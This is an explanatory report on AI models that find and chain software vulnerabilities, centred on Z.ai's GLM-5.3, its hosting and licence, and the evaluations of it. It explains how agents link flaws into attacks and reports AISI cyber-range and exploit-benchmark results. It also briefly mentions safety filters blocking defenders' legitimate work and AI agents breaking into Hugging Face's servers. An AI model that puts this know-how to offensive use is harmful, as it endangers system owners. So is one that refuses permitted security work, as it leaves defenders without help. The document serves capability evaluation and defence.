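# Security reviews for hosting AI models that can find and chain software vulnerabilities

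## Hosted models, open weights and exploit chains: the background

GLM-5.3 is a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, designed mainly for programming and for long tasks that it works through on its own. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had proved so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted two more weeks to test it and strengthen its controls. Z.ai released the weights in the last week of August under a new licence, which requires the largest companies that sell access to AI models to pass a security review by Z.ai before they make any commercial use of GLM-5.3.

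### Vulnerabilities, exploits and chains

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. CERT/CC, the oldest organisation that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, lists configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as sources, along with bad code, in its definition, *Vulnerability*. Suppose an online shop shows each invoice at a web address that ends in the invoice number. The shop checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an account can change the number and read a stranger's invoice.

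An *exploit* is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce a real effect. For the shop, it could be a short script that counts upward through the invoice numbers and saves every page. That exploit is trivial to write, but turning a flaw into an exploit is often hard. If a malformed picture crashes a photo viewer, the viewer has a flaw, but turning that crash into control of the computer can take an expert weeks, and sometimes nobody manages it. Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them are separate skills, and a model can be excellent at the first and mediocre at the second.

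A single exploit may also gain an attacker very little. An *exploit chain* combines several exploits or attack steps so that each provides what the next one needs. For example, a flaw in a website's software might let an outsider run commands on the server, but only from an account limited to the website's own files. A second flaw, in the operating system, might let any account on the machine gain administrator rights. An outsider can't use the second flaw alone because it requires access to an account, which the first flaw provides. With both flaws, the outsider can control the whole machine, and a password stored there may give access to another machine.

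Flaws that let an attacker run code on a server turn up regularly, as do flaws that raise an ordinary account's privileges. Anthropic (2026), the American developer of the Claude models, lists vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software, including a code-execution flaw in the website manager Joomla and two privilege flaws in the Linux kernel. Ranking flaws one at a time can underrate those that form a chain. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the manual for the standard severity score, has a separate section on chaining.

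### Agents, harnesses and dual-use

A language model by itself turns text into text. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and try again. If a programmer asks why a program crashes, a model without tools offers a guess, while an agent opens the source files, runs the program on a suspicious input, reads the error message, changes the input and runs it again, perhaps a hundred times.

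The model itself only writes out the command to run. Ordinary software, called the *harness*, carries out the command and returns the output. The harness also gives the model its tools, its memory and its budget of time or attempts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is one example. The harness and the model can come from different companies. Z.ai ran its security tests of GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release. The harness and the test environment also limit what the model can do. In one exploitation test described in Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), the agent had at most 300 rounds of interaction and could reach only a short list of internet addresses, enough to install basic tools. Someone who runs the same model in their own harness can lift all of these limits. When the customer of a hosted service supplies the harness, the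 host sees the requests and whatever results the harness sends back, but the commands run on computers that the host does not control.

*Dual-use* means useful to both defenders and attackers. In security work, even a single request can be dual-use. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3*, a page from a company that sells access to the model, has a sample prompt that asks for an audit of a code repository for "unsafe deserialization" and a plan to patch the code. Unsafe deserialization is a flaw in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an outsider may have tampered with. The code's owner would send this prompt, but someone planning to attack the code could also send it and ignore the patch plan.

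Safety filters that guess at a request's purpose block some defenders. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, ran into this after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in the summer of 2026. Its staff needed to analyze what the intruders had left, but the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified that work as an attempted attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used open models instead, including GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Attackers also use open tools. According to Axios, researchers at the security firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

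### Three ways to reach a model

A model's *developer* is the organisation that trained it. A *host* is a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells others access to it; the host may also be the developer. This business is called *model-as-a-service*, and it includes fine-tuning (further training on a customer's examples) as well as answering questions. Hosts include the *hyperscalers*, which are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and much smaller firms. Customers usually connect through an API, an interface that lets a program send a prompt and receive the model's answer.

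When a developer offers a model through its own API, every prompt passes through the developer's systems. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 this way before it published the weights. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) lists the price as $1.40 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $4.40 per million output tokens. A developer that hosts its own model can use the full range of *safeguards*: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, monitoring, and account rules. It can also ban customers. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had misused Claude and used what it learned from them to improve its safeguards.

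To the customer, a third-party host's API looks much like the developer's own. Doubleword sells GLM-5.3 at the same two prices as Z.ai, and at half those prices for batch jobs that can wait. But the prompts go to the host, and Z.ai's filters and account bans don't apply. Any refusals Z.ai trained into the weights carry over, though a host that holds the weights can train them away. Switching is easy because Doubleword accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so a program already written for that format needs only a new web address, key and model name. Some services hold no weights and only relay requests to a host and bill for them. They can still see prompts and drop customers.

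The remaining option is to download the weights and run them oneself, which for GLM-5.3 takes serious hardware. The model has 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes. That is a little over two bits per parameter, compared with sixteen in the uncompressed version, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy. Even this is far beyond an ordinary personal computer, so most users have good reason to use a host. For people who have the machines, the rest is easy. The instructions on Hugging Face consist of one command to install a serving program and another to start it, after which the computer answers requests in the same format as a commercial host. The machines can also be rented. A cloud company that rents out bare computers knows who is paying and can cancel the contract, but it does not normally see the inputs and outputs of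 the tenant's model.

For an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, control on the three routes looks like this:

| | Developer's own API | Third-party host's API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights in use | Developer | Host | User |
| Who sees the prompts | Developer | Host | User alone |
| Who can add safeguards | Developer, in the model and around it | Developer, in the model before release; host, in its own copy and around it | Developer, in the model before release; user, who can also remove them |
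| Who can cut off a user | Developer | Host | Nobody |

With a closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the weights private, a user has the first route and sometimes the second, if the developer has signed a contract with a host and can set conditions in it. With an open-weight model, all three routes exist, so a user banned by one host can go to another or buy hardware. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the same point in a joint paper for companies that run such models. They warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" when others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it would not be able to control how people modify or use the model after publication, Axios reports. A licence can forbid a use and give the developer grounds to sue, but it does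 not prevent someone from running the model for that use.

### Open weights, open source and the MIT licence

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but that term is older and comes from ordinary software, where it means that the source code is public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, does not accept licences that exclude particular people or kinds of use.

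An open-weight model can fall short of this in what the developer publishes or in what the licence allows. The weights are the end product of training, closer to a finished program than to its source code, and nobody can tell from them what data was used. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security say that developers of Chinese open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data, so outsiders have no assurance about how the training went or whether it served some hidden purpose. Separately, a developer can publish the same files under a permissive or restrictive licence.

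The MIT licence is among the most permissive licences. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the material, provided copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A host of any size can therefore put an MIT-licensed model on its servers, fine-tune it and charge for access without paying the developer, asking permission or reporting who its customers are. The licence also disclaims any warranty.

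Such terms became common among Chinese developers after DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). Z.ai used that licence for GLM-5.2 and earlier models, and still uses it for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the same release. The MIT licence has no provision for revoking permission, so hosts can keep running GLM-5.2 under it regardless of the terms Z.ai attaches to later models.

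### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

Anyone who finds a vulnerability, with or without a model, has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it immediately warns users, but it also alerts attackers before there is a fix. The usual approach is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which CERT/CC describes as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while the vulnerability is being fixed. The finder privately tells the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the software. The maintainer checks the report and prepares a fix, sometimes with a coordinator such as CERT/CC acting as an intermediary. The details stay secret, or under *embargo*, until an agreed date. CNCF's *Embargo Policy* forbids an open-source project's security contacts from publishing, sharing or even hinting at the information.

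According to Anthropic, after Claude found a flaw in the Firefox browser, one researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues confirmed it. The team then filed a report with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and attached a patch that Claude had written. In that time, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

An embargo has to end, or a slow maintainer could leave users exposed for years. A 90-day limit is customary, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, but CERT/CC typically plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, and OpenAI sets no deadline by default. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's own limit from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January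 2027. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a patch appears before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

This system developed around human finders, and models now supply reports faster than maintainers can deal with them. Z.ai announced at the launch of GLM-5.3 that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 were public then, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The backlog is large, although that ratio makes it look somewhat worse than it is, because many reports are recent and 3,225 of them went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms.

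Some maintainers have begun to doubt that the secrecy is worth the work. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Stanley (2026) described his projects' procedures as "bursting at the seams" under a 90-day embargo. He was tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw that someone found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Coopersmith (2026) quoted this passage in a reply under the same title and added that other maintainers, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. If Stanley's assumption holds, an embargo on such a flaw keeps the details from the public but gives little protection against an attacker with a comparable model.

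## How an agent links vulnerabilities into a complete attack

An attacker with such a model still has to turn a flaw into a complete attack. The agent does this in a loop of acting, reading the result and trying again.

### From a guess to a foothold

An agent might target a program on a company's server that turns customers' uploaded documents into preview images. If the agent has the source code, it starts by looking for places where the program uses data controlled by outsiders without checking it. Otherwise, the agent has to probe the service by sending it normal and odd documents and watching how it responds. Either way, the agent forms a hypothesis, for example that the program accepts whatever length a document declares for itself without checking it.

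The agent then makes and tests a document that declares a false length. Most such tests fail, but an error message might show that an earlier check rejected the document. In that case, the agent alters the document to get past that check and tries again.

If the program eventually crashes, the hypothesis was right, but so far the agent can only stop previews from appearing. To do more with the flaw, it has to learn which part of the document determines what goes wrong, then choose that part so that the program does something specific, such as revealing the contents of a file. Operating systems have defences against this.

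If the agent does get a controlled effect, it uses that effect to take the next step. For example, one of the files it can now read might hold the password to a storage system elsewhere in the company. The agent logs in and starts the loop again on this unfamiliar system.

### Why a chain is harder than a single bug

A chain needs bugs that fit together, because an earlier step has to supply each later step's precondition, whereas someone looking for a single bug can report any they find. If the preview program doesn't have permission to open the file with the password, its flaw still exists, but this chain no longer works.

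The number of possible combinations is also large, since ten plausible options at each of five steps give 100,000 sequences. An agent that can tell after each step whether it worked needs at most fifty tests, ten per step, which is why feedback matters so much. In practice the feedback is less reliable, because a step can work and still lead nowhere, and the agent then has to notice and go back.

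The agent also has to keep track, for hours, of which machines it can reach, which passwords it holds, what it has tried and what it has changed. Some of this information goes out of date, for example when a login expires or a service restarts. The record of a long run also outgrows what the model can take in at once, so the harness has to shorten it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which a summary written by the model replaces the earlier part of the running text whenever that text passes a limit, set at 130,000 tokens in the paper's main experiments. A password found early in the run is no help later if the summary leaves it out.

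Defenders can use the same skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had several models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. One model used under £150 in tokens to find a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. AISI reports that its engineers could follow the steps but thought a routine review would probably have missed them.

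### The arithmetic of steps and retries

If a chain has *n* steps and an agent completes each with probability *p*, independently of the others, one attempt at the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Small differences in reliability per step become large differences over a long chain:

| Reliability per step | Chain of 10 steps | Chain of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
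| 98% | 82% | 52% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 98% makes little difference in a one-step test, but it makes the agent about fifteen times as likely to complete a 32-step chain.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. An agent that completes a ten-step chain 35% of the time has about a 72% chance of completing it at least once in three attempts.

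Retrying the step that failed is far more efficient than restarting the chain. With a second try at any failed step, 90% reliability per step becomes 99%, and success on the ten-step chain rises from 35% to 90%. Two attempts at the whole chain give only a 58% chance that at least one succeeds. An agent that detects and recovers from its mistakes is therefore much more dangerous than one that makes as many mistakes but gives up.

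All of this assumes independence, which often fails. A chain may contain a step that the model can't do, however many times it tries. An average over many targets can hide this. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts across a large set of networks. If it has a 30% chance against each network, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries at any one of them. But the average would be the same if the model always beat three networks in ten and never beat the other seven, and in that case ten tries at a network would be no more likely to succeed than one.

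Attempts on a live target also affect each other. A failed attempt may set off an alarm, leading the defenders to change passwords or disconnect a machine, which makes the next attempt harder. Within a single attempt, a wrong conclusion made early can stay in the agent's notes and undermine every later step. But notes from a failed run can also help the attacker by giving the next run a head start, and if a network has several routes to the same goal, an agent that fails on one can still succeed by another.

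McFadyen and colleagues studied restarts, although not in cyberattacks, by comparing one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On two question-answering tests, the ten short runs did better by 19 and 28 percentage points. On three tests in which the model works in an environment that keeps its state, such as a code repository, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, and it appeared only near the largest budgets. Chaining resembles these last three tests, because an attempt that runs out of budget halfway has achieved little. For chained attacks, one long run is therefore probably worth more, and many short runs less, than the retry formula suggests.

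### "The Last Ones"

AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into one small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These challenges test little of a model's ability to chain vulnerabilities. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that they lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly, so AISI began to build whole simulated networks, known as *cyber ranges*.

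The range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, which requires exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent begins with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per run.

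Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (the same model after more training) finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 runs on AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had never completed that range.

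If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the formula would give a reliability of 96.3% per step for 3 successes in 10 and 98.4% for 6 in 10. So the newer checkpoint doubled its rate of complete attacks with an improvement of about two percentage points per step. An attacker who ran the April version ten times against such a network would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

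These figures are uncertain. Each result comes from only ten runs, so the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for April and 26% to 88% for May, and chance alone could explain the difference. The steps also vary in difficulty. If every step had a 96.3% success rate, an average run would complete about 18 steps, but AISI measured 22. The seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18, while the formula predicts 12. Mythos Preview evidently handled the early steps more reliably than the later ones. The implied reliability also includes recovery within a run, since an agent that fails a step can usually try it again.

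Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that it can't tell from its results whether the model lacked the technical skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The difference matters because more attempts won't supply a missing skill, but a better harness might well help a model that loses track of its plan.

The Last Ones is also easier than a well-run company network. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Its designers placed the vulnerabilities in sequence, so a route always exists. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks on its own once given access. The 97% figure for ten tries depends heavily on the absence of alarms, because a real security team might respond after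 the first failure.

### A network with no planted route

AISI has since answered some of these objections with results published on 1 December 2026 from "Zero Energy", a range it built with the American security firm SpecterOps without planting an attack path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company with three separately administered Windows networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The agent started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

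| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

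The Zero Energy counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in that headline is the time of the fastest run. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

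AISI's description of how the models worked closely matches the textbook loop. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, also fit this description. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks that require a model to adapt its plan and recover from failed steps.

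Some of the old limits remain, however. Zero Energy had no security staff or incident responders, and AISI had switched off both the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that should have required further attacks to reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models would probably do better with more money or a human guide, and worse against defenders watching for attacks. But the strongest models can now do more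 than follow a path someone has laid out for them.

### How the ability appeared in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement comes from post-training, in which a developer further trains a model on particular tasks after it has learned from a huge body of text. Under the label "Emergent Cyber Capability", Z.ai reports in its model card that this ability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. It also reports that the gains were largest further up the exploitation chain, the stages from finding a flaw to making full use of it. The score on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, rose from 77.2 to 84.5, while the score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The gains differ partly because the CyberGym score was already high and had less room to rise.

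Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is better at reviewing code and finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete attack operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*.

"Emergent" usually describes an ability that appears in a model without anyone having trained for it, so the word fits GLM-5.3's cyber skills badly. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to get better at finding vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, makes the weaker claim that Z.ai wanted a model that finds flaws, and that its skill at building exploits grew beyond what the company intended. But the same article says that the model improved by pursuing "available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities". If Z.ai's environments did reward exploitation,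 then Z.ai trained the model to exploit flaws as well as find them.

Even without such rewards, some spillover was predictable. To confirm a flaw, an agent usually has to trigger it, which takes the same cycle of guessing, running and reading errors as the first half of an exploit. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on long programming tasks and split the records of long attempts into compacted segments so that the model could learn from them. This gave the model practice in keeping track of state, which a chain also requires. Because a chain works only if every step does, steady progress on each step can look like a sudden leap when someone first measures the complete chain.

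So Z.ai may well have been surprised by the speed, but it had deliberately trained most of the skills involved. Outsiders can't easily judge how much practice in exploitation the training included, because Z.ai did not disclose the training data specific to GLM-5.3 at launch. GLM-5.2's weights are public under the MIT licence, and Z.ai turned that model into GLM-5.3 by post-training alone, so another organisation with enough computing power and suitable practice environments could attempt the same.

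## What tests show about models' ability to exploit software

Z.ai's evidence for GLM-5.3's cyber skills comes mainly from three public benchmarks: CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In the versions Z.ai used, all three give the model a known flaw. They differ in what the model must then do with the flaw, from crashing the program to running code of its choice.

### CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw

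*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for failures. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw's type, cause and rough location. It must then write an input that triggers the flaw.

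The benchmark runs this input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. Both versions contain a *sanitizer*, extra code that crashes the program when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the new one doesn't, because the input must then have hit the flaw that the fix removed.

Reproducing a known flaw from a public report is hard for people. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which experts needed about five hours to do it. However, CyberGym requires the agent to crash the program but not to control what happens afterwards. It covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it contains nothing like the online shop's invoice flaw. Z.ai presents it as a test of "vulnerability discovery", but the agent is given a description of the flaw, so part of the discovery is already done.

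Results depend heavily on how much the agent is told in advance. noze quotes results for an older model, GPT-4.1, which succeeded on 3.5% of tasks with the source code alone, 9.4% with the description added, and 17.1% when it also had a trace of the original crash and the fix. Z.ai doesn't report in its model card how much information its model received, but it probably used the benchmark's standard setting of code plus description. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a later version with 920 flaws that also tests discovery and patching, but it still doesn't test exploitation.

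In 2025, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark. According to noze, Z.ai's scores on the public leaderboard rose from 23.5% with GLM-4.7 to 43.2% with GLM-5 and 68.7% with GLM-5.1.

### ExploitBench: from a crash to control

Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* to treating a crash as success, because most of the difficulty of exploitation comes after the crash. Their 41 tasks all concern V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent gets the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw, the fix and a set of debugging tools. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use.

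V8's normal defences stay on. One of them is a sandbox, a fenced-off region of memory that should contain the damage when V8 itself has a bug. An attacker therefore has to gain control inside the sandbox, break out of it, and only then take over the program. Lee and Brumley divide this climb into 16 "flags" at five stages. The last three columns show on how many of the 41 flaws a model captured at least one flag at each stage, in any of three runs:

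| What the agent has to show | Flags | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can reach the code that the fix changed | 2 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| It can trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 13 |
| It can locate, forge, read or write objects inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 3 |
| It can locate, read or write memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| It can redirect the program or run its own code | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

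The stages form an exploit chain inside a single program. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws to run its own code. GPT-5.5 did this with only one flaw, when it used OpenAI's Codex as its harness. GLM-5.1, two versions before GLM-5.3, could trigger about a third of the flaws but could rarely exploit them.

The grading is automatic and hard to fool. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The grader repeats this in three rounds with new numbers, so an exploit that succeeds only once by chance gets no credit.

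The overall score is the average share of flags captured, so a score of 54% doesn't mean that the model exploited 54% of the flaws. A model that captured every flag at the first three stages and none at the last two would score 9 out of 16, or 56%, without leaving the sandbox.

ExploitBench doesn't test whether models can find vulnerabilities, and it covers only one program, V8, which it runs by itself. In Chrome, a second sandbox surrounds the whole process that displays a page, and an attacker would need another exploit to escape it.

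### ExploitGym: a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. Of its 898 tasks, 520 are in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw, so it starts where a successful CyberGym run ends. The agent has two hours to turn this input into a working exploit.

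Each target holds a secret text that the agent can get only by running code with privileges it should not have. A run counts as a success only if the agent submits this text and a second AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the run and confirms that the exploit used the flaw named in the task. When two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand, GPT-5.5 as judge agreed with them on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56.

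This second condition makes the models look less dangerous than they are, because an attacker would not care which flaw worked. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, but only 157 counted because it used a different flaw in the other 69. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks and got credit for 120.

In the main runs, the researchers switched off standard protections such as address randomisation, which places parts of a program at random locations in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are. When the researchers switched the protections back on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120.

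In one run, GPT-5.4 built a working exploit from a five-line input that crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal version. The agent worked out the cause and changed the input so that the normal version read past the end of an object. It used this to read any memory in the process, then redirected a function call and ran the program that reveals the secret. GPT-5.4 could not do this with the protections on.

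A perfect score may be impossible, since some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Together, all the models solved 239 tasks, including those solved in some six-hour runs. The benchmark gives no credit for partial progress and has no tasks on Windows or phones. Like ExploitBench, it ends when the model controls one target, whereas an intruder in a company network has to move on to other machines.

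### Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3

Z.ai used a later set of 869 ExploitGym tasks. Z.ai's model card gives the following scores, here with the ExploitGym counts converted to shares:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 (12.1%) | 130 (15.0%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 (3.3%) | 39 (4.5%) |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 (4.1%) | 70 (8.1%) |
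| Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 (20.8%) | 247 (28.4%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 (24.9%) | 293 (33.7%) |

On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 is level with the best American models in the table. Its 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, too few to show that it is better. On the two exploitation tests, it is clearly behind. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3 in two hours, and GLM-5.3 didn't catch up even when given six hours.

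CyberGym may understate the differences between strong models, because they all score around 80% and the remaining tasks do little to separate them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The two models looked similar on tests where scores were near the maximum, and the gap appeared only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. So GLM-5.3 may trail at finding flaws too, by a margin that CyberGym can no longer measure.

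GLM-5.3 is a large improvement over GLM-5.2, but a better harness could account for some of its rise on ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai's footnote on that test mentions running only GLM-5.3, and the figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are identical to those from a joint test by the British and American governments, so Z.ai probably copied them. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, and the choice of harness can change the result. Lee and Brumley found that GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws in their plain harness and on 20 in Codex. The harness probably doesn't account for most of the rise, because Lee and Brumley found much larger differences between models than between harnesses.

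News reports disagree about which model's scores appear in the Anthropic row. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes them to Mythos 5, while Axios attributes them to Fable 5. Axios's attribution matches the model card, where the heading is "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The heading suggests that another model takes over when Fable 5 blocks a request.

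But at least one of the numbers may well have come from Mythos 5. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's comparison table for GPT-5.6 lists the same ExploitBench score, 78%, for Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the right name for the column Z.ai published, but the column's ExploitBench figure is weak evidence of what an ordinary Fable 5 customer could do.

### What "two hours" means

The two and six hours in Z.ai's ExploitGym results are adjusted times. Z.ai calculated how long each model's text generation would take at a standard speed for that model, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. It then added the time spent on everything else, such as running the agent's commands.

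noze concludes that the models competed on an equal number of tokens. That would be right if Z.ai had applied one speed to all of them. With a separate speed for each model, two hours of pure generation allow:

- GLM-5.3: 115 × 7,200 seconds = 828,000 tokens
- Kimi K3: 40 × 7,200 seconds = 288,000 tokens

The real totals are lower, because running commands uses up some of the time, but GLM-5.3 still gets almost three times as many tokens.

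The way others run the benchmark supports this reading. Wang, Schiller and colleagues set a limit in real time, which gives a faster model more tokens. OpenAI used a similar conversion for its own models. According to a footnote in its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it ran ExploitGym on an unusually fast version of its API, then adjusted the times to the speed it expected for the public version. This conversion removes chance effects, such as a busy server on the day of the test, but keeps the advantage of a fast model.

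Speed explains part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3. Kimi K3 can generate up to 864,000 tokens in six hours, about as many as GLM-5.3 can in two. With roughly equal tokens, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70, so the lead shrinks from about 3:1 to 3:2.

The relevant comparison depends on the attacker. An intruder in a live network may have to finish before someone notices, in which case a fast model on a fast host helps a lot. Someone preparing an exploit on their own machine can leave a slow model running overnight, so the cost per token matters more to them than speed. Lee and Brumley avoid the issue by limiting turns instead of time.

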